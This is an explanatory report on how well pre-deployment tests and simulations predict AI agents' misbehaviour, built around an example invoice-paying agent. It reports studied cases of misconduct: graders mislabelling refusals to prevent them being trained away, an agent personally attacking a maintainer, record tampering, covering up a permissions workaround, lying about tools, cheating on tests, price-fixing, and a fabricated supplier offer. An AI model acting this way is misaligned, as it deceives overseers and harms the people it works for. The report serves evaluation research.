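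This comparison is much cleaner than the one for pressure because the agent had the same number of chances under both names. The result matters to deployers because programmers often choose tool names for convenience. If the invoice agent has a function for paying unverified accounts, the agent might be more likely to use a function named "quick payment" than one named "pay unverified account".

Lynch and colleagues got an even sharper result when they asked 2026 models to grade records of another AI agent's work, a job that AI companies increasingly give to AI. In all 18 records, an agent had refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work would support mass surveillance. The models had to label the agent "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

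One sentence in the grader's instructions described how the labelled records would be used. In the standard version, records marked non-compliant would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, records marked compliant would be used to discourage similar behaviour. A third version left the sentence out. Each model graded 90 times under each version.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the standard version, 27.8% without the sentence and 16.7% in the reversed version. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3% in the reversed one. The records and the correct answer were the same in all versions, so the stated consequence clearly affected the labels. In their written reasoning, some models acknowledged that the agent had refused but objected to training that behaviour away.

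Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the standard version, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.1%. This does not show that they are more reliable graders in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and other models might respond to different subjects.

They then tried two remedies. The first was a stricter definition that counted even an ethical refusal as non-compliance. This cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels in the standard version from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its responses now contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. Opus 4.8 did better, giving the correct label 92.2% of the time.

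The other remedy kept the original definition but added "decline to label" as a permitted answer. Wrong labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Opus 4.8. This made the output more honest, but the grading still did not get done, because most Claude models declined and none gave the correct label.

The invoice agent could have a similar option to hold an invoice and refer it to a person. An agent that can only pay or reject has no good choice when a purchase order is missing. The grading experiment suggests that this kind of option could prevent some bad decisions but would also create extra work for staff. If the agent refers a quarter of the firm's 40 daily invoices, someone has to look at ten a day.

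### Missing access and faults

In several of these experiments, the agent cannot finish its job within the rules because the safe tool never works or the database holds too few eligible patients. Jiang and Tang argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that this situation itself puts pressure on the agent. In their experiments, agents with no compliant way to complete a task sacrificed safety to get it done. More advanced reasoning made safety decline faster, because the models used it to justify unsafe actions.

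Missing access and broken tools are common in offices. The invoice agent may find that a supplier is not in the firm's records, that it has no permission to open a purchase order or that the bank's page has timed out. It could stop and report the problem or look for another way to get the invoice paid. If these problems make agents more likely to work around their restrictions, a firm could increase its risk by giving an agent too little access as well as too much.

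Incidents from real use offer some support for this idea. In the AISI incident, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable. Lynch and colleagues describe another case, in which a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's misaligned actions are rare but can be very concerning, and one of its case studies is about covering up a permissions workaround.

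These incidents show that agents sometimes respond badly to an obstacle, but not how much the obstacle raises the risk. To measure that, researchers would also need to count how often agents behaved well despite similar obstacles, and how often they misbehaved without any obstacle.

The controlled experiments also don't show how much faults change what an agent does. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiment the safe tool never worked, so there is no way to tell how much its failure contributed to the use of the forbidden one. None of the 12 features in the AISI experiment is a fault. Li and colleagues did notice that models differed sharply when file paths were wrong or documentation was out of date. Some investigated and others made things up, which suggests that the response to a fault depends heavily on the model.

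A firm could run the missing comparison itself by giving the agent the same batch of test invoices twice, once with every system working and once with the purchase orders unavailable. It could then count how many invoices the agent pays without the required check in each run.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence varies considerably by feature. In the table, "causal" means that researchers changed the feature while holding the rest of the setting fixed or varying it at random.

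| Feature | Evidence | Size and stability of the effect | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal or conflict of goals | Causal, across 11 workplaces | Roughly 1.5 times for each, usually in the same direction | Late 2025 |
| Instructions to avoid misconduct or consult people | Causal, across 11 workplaces | Among the largest of the 12 features | Late 2025 |
| Threat of replacement | Causal | Less consistent, and training can reduce it | Late 2025 |
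| Human review | Causal | Small and inconsistent | Late 2025 |
| Name of a forbidden tool | Causal | From almost nothing to nearly four times, depending on the model | Mid-2025 |
| Repeated urgent messages | Partly causal, since the number of chances also changed | Unclear | Mid-2025 |
| Wording of a target | Causal | Small on average, in either direction for individual models | 2026 |
| Having a target at all | Plausible | Unknown, since every scenario had one | 2026 |
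| Stated consequence of a label | Causal, for one kind of task | Very large for Claude models, small for most others | 2026 |
| Missing access or a broken tool | Plausible, from incidents and scenarios without a comparison | Unknown | 2026 |

The invoice firm should pay most attention to its instructions, because several experiments show that instructions affect what an agent does, and they are easy to change. It should pay nearly as much attention to cases where the agent lacks access it needs. The evidence for their effect is weaker, but they will certainly occur.

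### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the risk?

A sceptic can object that researchers designed these workplaces to make models misbehave, and this is largely true. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their workplaces and modified them until some appeared. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and warn that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were working with. A model may also act differently if it suspects a test, or treat an unlikely story as role-play.

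Deliberately searching for misbehaviour can even make a feature look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario with a threat to the AI, adjusts it until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds that the misbehaviour becomes less common. The threat may not have caused the misbehaviour. The researcher selected a version that happened to produce a high rate, so almost any change would tend to lower it.

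The AISI team tried to avoid this problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes their comparisons between features more credible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish how well the results carry over to natural settings.

Despite these problems, artificial scenarios are useful because they can make failures common enough to detect a change with far fewer runs. Suppose the invoice agent makes a wrong payment once in 2,000 invoices. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold increase in the odds of a wrong payment would require roughly 157,000 test invoices under each version of the instructions, which is more than 15 years of the firm's invoices. In a scenario where the agent already fails 20% of the time, about 530 runs under each version would be enough to detect the same change in the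 odds.

The results are therefore evidence about which features affect behaviour, not about how often misconduct will occur at work. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark does not support estimates of incident rates in deployment. For example, GPT-5.5's 21.2% violation rate on their scenarios does not imply that it would mishandle a fifth of a firm's invoices.

This reply to the sceptic only partly works, because sensitivity may not carry over to real workplaces either. A conflict of goals that fills several paragraphs of a fictional scenario may affect a model more than a mild disagreement in a real office. The behaviour may also have an innocent explanation. Recent Claude models responded very strongly to conflict in the chip-purchase scenario, but they often withheld the email to ask the user for clarification. An assessor can put some trust in the direction of an effect that recurs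 across many workplaces, less in its size, and almost none in the underlying rates.

### When a small change undoes an earlier result

An accurate test result may no longer apply after a change that staff regard as trivial. Li and colleagues compared two scenarios in which an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Each figure comes from at most 24 runs, and the scenarios differ in more than one detail, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But someone who had tested only the grant scenario would have badly underestimated the rate of violations in the journal scenario.

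Lynch and colleagues also saw behavior differ between versions of a scenario in which an agent discovers that its company is misreporting a safety result. In the final version, Claude Opus 4.5 never sent confidential information outside the company in 20 runs. It sometimes did so in earlier versions, where a human colleague played a more active part.

Some features have opposite effects on different models. In the AISI experiment, adding irrelevant material to the workplace made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and had almost no effect on Google's. A firm that tested its agent with a tidy inbox could not predict from general research whether the agent would misbehave more with a cluttered one.

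Replacing the model can matter as much as changing the workplace. On the same 40 scenarios, the violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. Between two versions of Gemini Pro, it fell from 55.6% to 43.8%, though that drop could be partly due to chance. A developer's update can therefore invalidate a deployer's test even if the deployer changes nothing.

Agents also behave differently across runs of the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues put models on the laptop of a fictional company founder who wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to send a misleading notice, and in at least one it warned the investors without permission, so a firm that ran the test only once could have seen any of these behaviours.

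Differences between the test and production environments may also matter. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts of a model's behaviour with what it did after release, these differences accounted for most of the largest errors.

An assessor should therefore record a test result with the exact configuration that produced it: the model version, the full instructions, the names and descriptions of the tools, any targets, and the options the agent has when it cannot proceed. If one of these changes, the old result becomes weaker evidence, and the assessor has to decide whether to repeat the test.

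Repeating every test after every edit would be impractical, but the invoice firm could keep a fixed set of difficult cases, run each one several times before and after a change, and compare the results. The cases might include an invoice without a purchase order, a supplier with new bank details, a bank page that fails halfway through a payment, and a manager who wants everything paid by five o'clock. With such a small set, the firm would miss a 1.5-fold increase in a rare error, but it could catch a jump like the one that followed the renaming of o4-mini's tools.

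## How well can a simulated deployment stand in for the real one?

To estimate how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work, an assessor has to test it on ordinary cases rather than contrived scenarios. A company that already runs an AI model has many such cases in its records and can present them to a new model before releasing it. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and has started using it alongside its other safety tests. The new model never touches a live system, so the test cannot leak data or move money.

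### Replaying past conversations

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT, where people are still using GPT-5.2. The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
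4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions for each, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble. The last step is less common in safety testing, and it lets outsiders judge how much to trust the next forecast.

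The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results are about chat, because the team left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, such as a request to check an invoice.

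Each simulation covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That is plausible for chat, where a lie or forbidden content is usually visible in one message. It is less reassuring for an agent, which might cause harm through a series of actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details on Monday and paying the new account on Thursday.

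Only the GPT-5.4 results come close to a true forecast, since the team worked out the others in hindsight. The team registered its GPT-5.4 predictions before the model's release in March 2026, then improved its software and filed revised predictions in April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer will want to know at least whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. These prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and they cover only disallowed content, such as hate speech. Across three releases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted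 the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven.

The simulation's advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks from these numbers. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where none of the models failed on the prompts, so the prompts could not predict a direction of change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

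The forecast rates also followed the observed rates closely. Across 60 comparisons, each for one type of misbehaviour in one release, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

A correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for the simulation than it sounds, because a forecaster who copied the previous model's rates would also score well. Some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. In the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88 across the 20 categories, and the previous model's rates correlate with them at about 0.87.

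For this reason, the study's main test compared the simulation with a forecast of no change, and the simulation did not beat it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before the release which categories will have them.

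Four of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning suggests are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

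The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting the action as a search, would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking also tripled, to 21 times the predicted level.

Errors of this size could lead the invoice firm to expect a minor loss when it faces a serious one. If the earlier figure of one attempted wrong payment in every 2,000 came from a simulation that was off by a factor of 1.5, the true expected loss would be $4,000 or $9,000 a year instead of $6,000. If the simulation had underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, the expected loss would be $126,000 a year.

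The simulation is somewhat better at finding new kinds of misbehaviour than these misses imply. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's audit found it in a simulation of that release, so the audit would have warned OpenAI before release. But this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

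### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own real conversations. This lets them split the total error into two factors:

> forecast ÷ observed rate = (forecast ÷ rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations ÷ observed rate)

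The left factor measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. In the right factor, the model and the conversations are the same, so any gap must come from the replay software and its tools. If one factor is too high and the other is too low, the errors partly cancel.

If the replay environment had matched ChatGPT exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause of the mismatch was that the replay generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

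OpenAI treats this as good news because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict how people will use a new product. It is less encouraging for the invoice firm, which would have to imitate a bank's payment page, a mail server and the habits of its suppliers. OpenAI was trying to copy a system it had built and could inspect, and the mismatch still produced a 21-fold error.

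The age of the records also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one release and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. The team concludes that it might have done better using only the most recent conversations. For the invoice firm, that would mean replaying last month's invoices rather than last year's.

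### Imitating an agent's tools

A chat model can often write its next reply from the conversation alone, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the agent opens a purchase order, the simulation has to supply one. ToolEmu (2023), by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, introduced the idea of using a second language model to imitate the tools, so that researchers can test an agent without building each tool. The second model reads the agent's command and writes a response that the real tool might have given.

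Williams and colleagues applied this idea to coding agents inside OpenAI. They took about 120,000 trajectories in which employees had used an agent based on GPT-5.4, replaced that model with the unreleased GPT-5.5 for the final turn, and had a copy of GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. The imitating model had four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including a failure such as a lost connection
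- the code as it stood at the time, in a closed container where commands could actually run
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

Realism was measured by showing another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same trajectory and asking it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from random guessing.

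The study also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own trajectories, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real records. This is better evidence than the realism score because it concerns the behaviour an assessor wants to forecast. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study does not compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's behaviour after employees began using it, so the method's accuracy for a new agent is still unknown.

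### Why a realistic simulation can still give a wrong forecast

One clear benefit of realism is that a model is less likely to behave well merely because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own trajectories into tests and real use. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones and far below the 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests.

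They also looked for signs of this in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of conventional alignment tests. A simulation made from real conversations therefore removes much of this distortion, at least in chat.

A realistic simulation can still produce a wrong forecast. ChatGPT replays looked almost as ordinary to the model as real conversations, yet replays of this kind produced the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. A realism score counts every difference between the simulation and the record, whether or not it affects the agent's conduct. Suppose a simulated bank looks exactly like the firm's payment page but never times out. A judge might find nothing wrong with it, but the firm would not learn whether its agent pays twice after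 a timeout.

The 49.5% score may also overstate how well the simulation works for assessing risk. The tool simulator can produce a realistic result by copying the recorded answer when the new model repeats what the old one did, but it has much less to copy when the new model tries something the old one never tried. An assessor most needs accurate results in those cases, because a new kind of misbehaviour usually starts with an action that is missing from the record.

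An experiment on coding agents supports treating a simulation's realism and its ability to predict behavior as separate questions. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools for another. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix programs and told it not to alter the tests, though each task included a test it could not pass honestly. In some runs, the model inventing the situation could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code. With these materials, a judge comparing simulated and real records mistook the simulation for the real one in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

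This could mean that Sonnet 4.5 cheats at the same rate whether or not a task looks real. Or 32.8% may still not have been convincing enough, since, as Kissane and colleagues point out, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain. Either way, the invoice firm should not assume that a more realistic-looking simulation will produce a different result.

Some situations look fake however good the materials are. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the real materials left the score near 0%. Rewriting the story raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new story raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. The firm's agent might likewise mistake a forged invoice in its real inbox for a test.

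### Simulating work in a place that has never had an agent

OpenAI's method starts from records of an earlier model doing the same job. The invoice firm has no such records, but it has some of what a replay requires.

| What a replay requires | What OpenAI had | What the invoice firm has |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Conversations and trajectories from the previous model | A year of emails and about 10,000 invoices |
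| The state of the systems at the time | The code as it stood at each moment | Dated backups of the supplier records, if someone kept them |
| Examples of how the tools respond | A collection of past calls and responses | The bank's test environment, if it offers one |
| A way to grade the result | Graders that OpenAI had already validated | The clerk's decision, and any mistakes that came to light later |
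| Outcomes to check the forecast against | Conversations after the release | Nothing until the agent has real access |

The firm could pick several hundred recent invoices at random and restore the supplier records to how they stood when each one arrived. The agent would then handle each case from the first email to a payment in a simulated bank, and someone would compare its decisions with the clerk's. Where they differed, a person would have to work out which decision was right, since the clerk may have paid a false invoice without anyone noticing.

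This would be a much better test than a set of invented invoices, because the emails would have the real mixture of missing order numbers, duplicate attachments and impatient reminders. The firm can also write the agent's instructions and tool descriptions before the agent has done any work, and this is the kind of material that made Kissane and colleagues' simulations more convincing.

Records of human work leave out much of what people did. When a supplier's bank details changed, the clerk may have phoned the supplier or asked a colleague, and neither conversation would be in the inbox. If the agent asks during the replay whether anyone has confirmed the new account, the simulator has to invent an answer, and that answer may determine whether the payment counts as safe.

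Human records also describe an office that a human has kept in order. Once the agent is at work, its mistakes will enter the supplier records and affect its later decisions. A replay that restores the clerk's records before every invoice can't show these mistakes accumulating. The firm could find some of this by letting the agent work through a whole month in sequence without correcting the records, but the suppliers' recorded emails would then stop matching what the agent had done.

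Another organisation's records might fill some of the gaps, and OpenAI has measured how much accuracy is lost by such a substitution in chat. WildChat is a public collection of volunteers' conversations with the much older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent records to 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

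This is a surprisingly small loss for two-year-old conversations with different users. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also found that the WildChat conversations, which are older than GPT-5.1, brought out that model's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. So records that contain no trace of a new model's quirks can still bring them out, which is encouraging for a firm that has only a clerk's records.

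In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the raw errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. A few extreme cases probably inflate that number, since the same analysis gives an average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories. The comparison also used ChatGPT, where agent work is less common than in OpenAI's coding product. Nobody in these studies measured how well tests on one firm's invoices would predict an agent's behaviour at another firm.

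Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method is robust to "step-changes in model affordances". All their releases were successive versions of one product. The invoice firm plans a much larger change, from having no agent to having one that can send money. Even years of records from an agent that only drafted payments would contain no case in which the agent's own action moved money, and no fraudster would yet have had a reason to study how to deceive the agent.

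### When another model plays the customer

Replayed records also don't contain other people's responses to the agent. If the agent asks a supplier for a missing order number, the supplier's reply will depend on the question, so it can't be taken from last year's emails. Researchers usually have another AI model play the other person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well a model can stand in for a human user. They used τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent helps customers of an airline and an online shop, following company policy and changing records in a database. A model normally plays the customer, but the researchers also recruited 451 people to play the same customers in the same 165 tasks, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

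The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It completed more when most general-purpose models played them, up to 77.8% with the easiest model. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, about three times as often as people. The simulated customers also tended to give every detail at once, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing.

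A simulated supplier would probably make the invoice agent's job easier in the same way. It might write that invoice 4471 for $1,850, under purchase order 2210, is nine days overdue. A real supplier might write "any news on this??" in reply to an old email about something else, and the agent would have to find the right invoice before deciding whether to pay.

Making the simulated customers more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Stronger models were not reliably better at imitating people either.

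Simulated customers can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in four countries, with GPT-4o as the agent. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks on which it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of those on which it had succeeded 60% of the time.

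Part of this pattern may be due to chance. The researchers ran each task only five times to judge its difficulty, so some tasks with no successes probably had none by chance and would have looked easier if run again. But results also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Sonnet 4.5.

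Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulation represented some people worse than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and tests with simulated customers predicted its results less accurately for the second group. An invoice agent could treat suppliers unequally for similar reasons, for example by holding more invoices from those whose emails it finds harder to follow. A test with uniformly polite simulated suppliers would not reveal this.

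The people in both studies were playing a part, with no flight to catch or money at stake, so the gap between simulated users and real customers could be larger. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulated users valuable for quick, repeatable comparisons. They recommend testing widely with simulations, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. The invoice firm could do this cheaply by asking a few of its staff to write to the agent as suppliers, perhaps with a small prize for anyone who gets a false invoice paid.

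### Do simulated businesses predict real ones?

The closest thing to a direct comparison between simulated and real deployments involves vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether AI models can keep a simple simulated vending business going for months. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies. Customers are represented by a formula in which sales fall as prices rise and vary with the weather and the day of the week, so they can't complain or haggle.

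By the end of March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, had put an agent in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes about a month of this work, and *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) covers a later period with newer models and better tools.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
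|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best results | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent | Anthropic staff, then journalists as well |
| Purchases | Simulated suppliers | Andon Labs staff posing as a wholesaler | Web research, with a person involved in every purchase |
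| Result | An average of $2,217.93 from a $500 start | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks, but still easy to exploit |

Taken at face value, the simulation was far too optimistic. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than twice the $844.05 earned by the one person who tried the task. In the real shop, a newer Claude model lost money. Staff persuaded it to give out discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end the staff discount, but it was offering discounts again within days.

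The comparison is imperfect because the model, the tools and the goods on sale also changed in the move to the real world, and there was only one shop. But customers in Vending-Bench could not send messages, which is a convincing explanation for much of the gap. Petersson gave it as the biggest reason in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, and most of the agent's expensive mistakes began with a message from a customer. Running Vending-Bench more times would not have revealed this weakness.

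The simulation was a better guide to the agent's stranger failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied enormously around their average, and its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In that run it wrongly believed that an order had arrived, became increasingly alarmed when it could not stock the machine, announced that the business was closing and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. In the real shop, Sonnet 3.7 invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee, said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and then sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Nobody could have predicted these details from the simulation, but someone who had read its worst runs would have known that a small misunderstanding could grow into something bizarre.

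For the invoice firm, this means reading the worst trajectories from a simulation as carefully as the average result. It also means checking who or what can influence the agent in the real office and making sure the simulation includes them all.

Phase two went better partly because Anthropic made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The agent was still easily fooled. One employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected the shop's chief executive, and it was ready to sign an onion contract of a kind that US law forbids. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far", though it had some reason to say so because it was publicising its own real-world experiment.

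Andon Labs has since built some of these lessons into the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries. These changes make it more realistic, but a simulation improved this way mainly contains problems that someone has already met, and the invoice firm's agent will face different ones.

Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026), which surveys them, notes that they mainly score the money an agent makes, and that final results reveal little about why it succeeded or failed. These results can also hide how the agent made the money. In the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Petersson described simulated businesses in which competing agents agreed to fix prices, and one in which an agent invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better deal. Nobody had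 told the agents to do either, and a profit score would have counted both as successes.

Newer models sometimes notice that the business is simulated, which makes it hard to know what such conduct would mean in a real one. Petersson reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty product on the grounds that a simulated customer could not be harmed. A slide from the talk, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, quotes the model's reasoning that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The model might treat a real customer fairly, or it might have refused the refund for some other reason.

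Andon Labs now also runs real businesses with agents in charge, including a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. In these businesses, problems arise that no one scripted. At the café, Google's Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. The café seemed to do better after Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, but Gemini had been in charge during the unusual publicity of the opening, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models. Andon Labs can't repeat the opening of its only café with a different agent.

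Petersson proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and letting the copy continue as a simulation. Andon Labs tried this after Gemini, which was running one of the radio stations, granted a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. The team copied the station and sent the same request to four models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Petersson also reported that the models showed far fewer signs of recognising a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

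This makes it possible to measure how often something that happened once would happen again, at least for one request in one setting. The invoice firm could use the same method to find out what its agent would have done if a suspicious email had arrived on a busier day, or if a different model had received it. But the copy has to start from an agent's own working history, so the firm could not do this until its agent had worked for a while, perhaps preparing payments for a person to send.

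## What can tests before deployment not show?

Suppose the invoice firm runs its agent on 1,000 past invoices in a simulated bank and finds no wrong payments. This result puts an upper limit on the agent's error rate, though a higher one than many people would expect. The limit applies only to situations like those in the simulation, and only if the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests.

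### Failures too rare to appear

If the agent mishandles each invoice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

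> p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 wrong payments among the year's 10,000. If the firm's checks stop four out of five of these and each one that gets through costs $6,000, as in the earlier example, the firm would lose $36,000 a year instead of $6,000.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. But trials often miss a rare failure, so seeing none is weak evidence that the rate is very low.

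| True failure rate | Wrong payments attempted per year | Chance that 1,000 trials show at least one | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 39% | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

The firm would need three years of invoices to have a good chance of seeing a failure that happens once a year. The earlier one-in-500 yearly chance of losing the whole $3 million, spread evenly over the invoices, is one in 5 million per invoice. To rule out a higher rate, the firm would need 15 million trials without such a loss, or 1,500 years of invoices. That much testing is unrealistic, so the firm has to control this risk by limiting what the agent can reach.

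### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent of the others. Suppose the 1,000 test invoices come from 50 suppliers, with 20 from each, and the agent reads a given supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The firm then has only 50 independent trials, and the agent could still misread the invoices of about 6% of suppliers. A set of 30,000 test invoices made by changing the dates and amounts on 1,000 real ones would have the same weakness.

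An agent's failures in the workplace can also happen all at once. An average of one wrong payment a year could mean one every year, or 40 on a single day every 40 years. A test that estimates only the average cannot distinguish these patterns, but the second is much more dangerous for a firm that reviews payments once a day.

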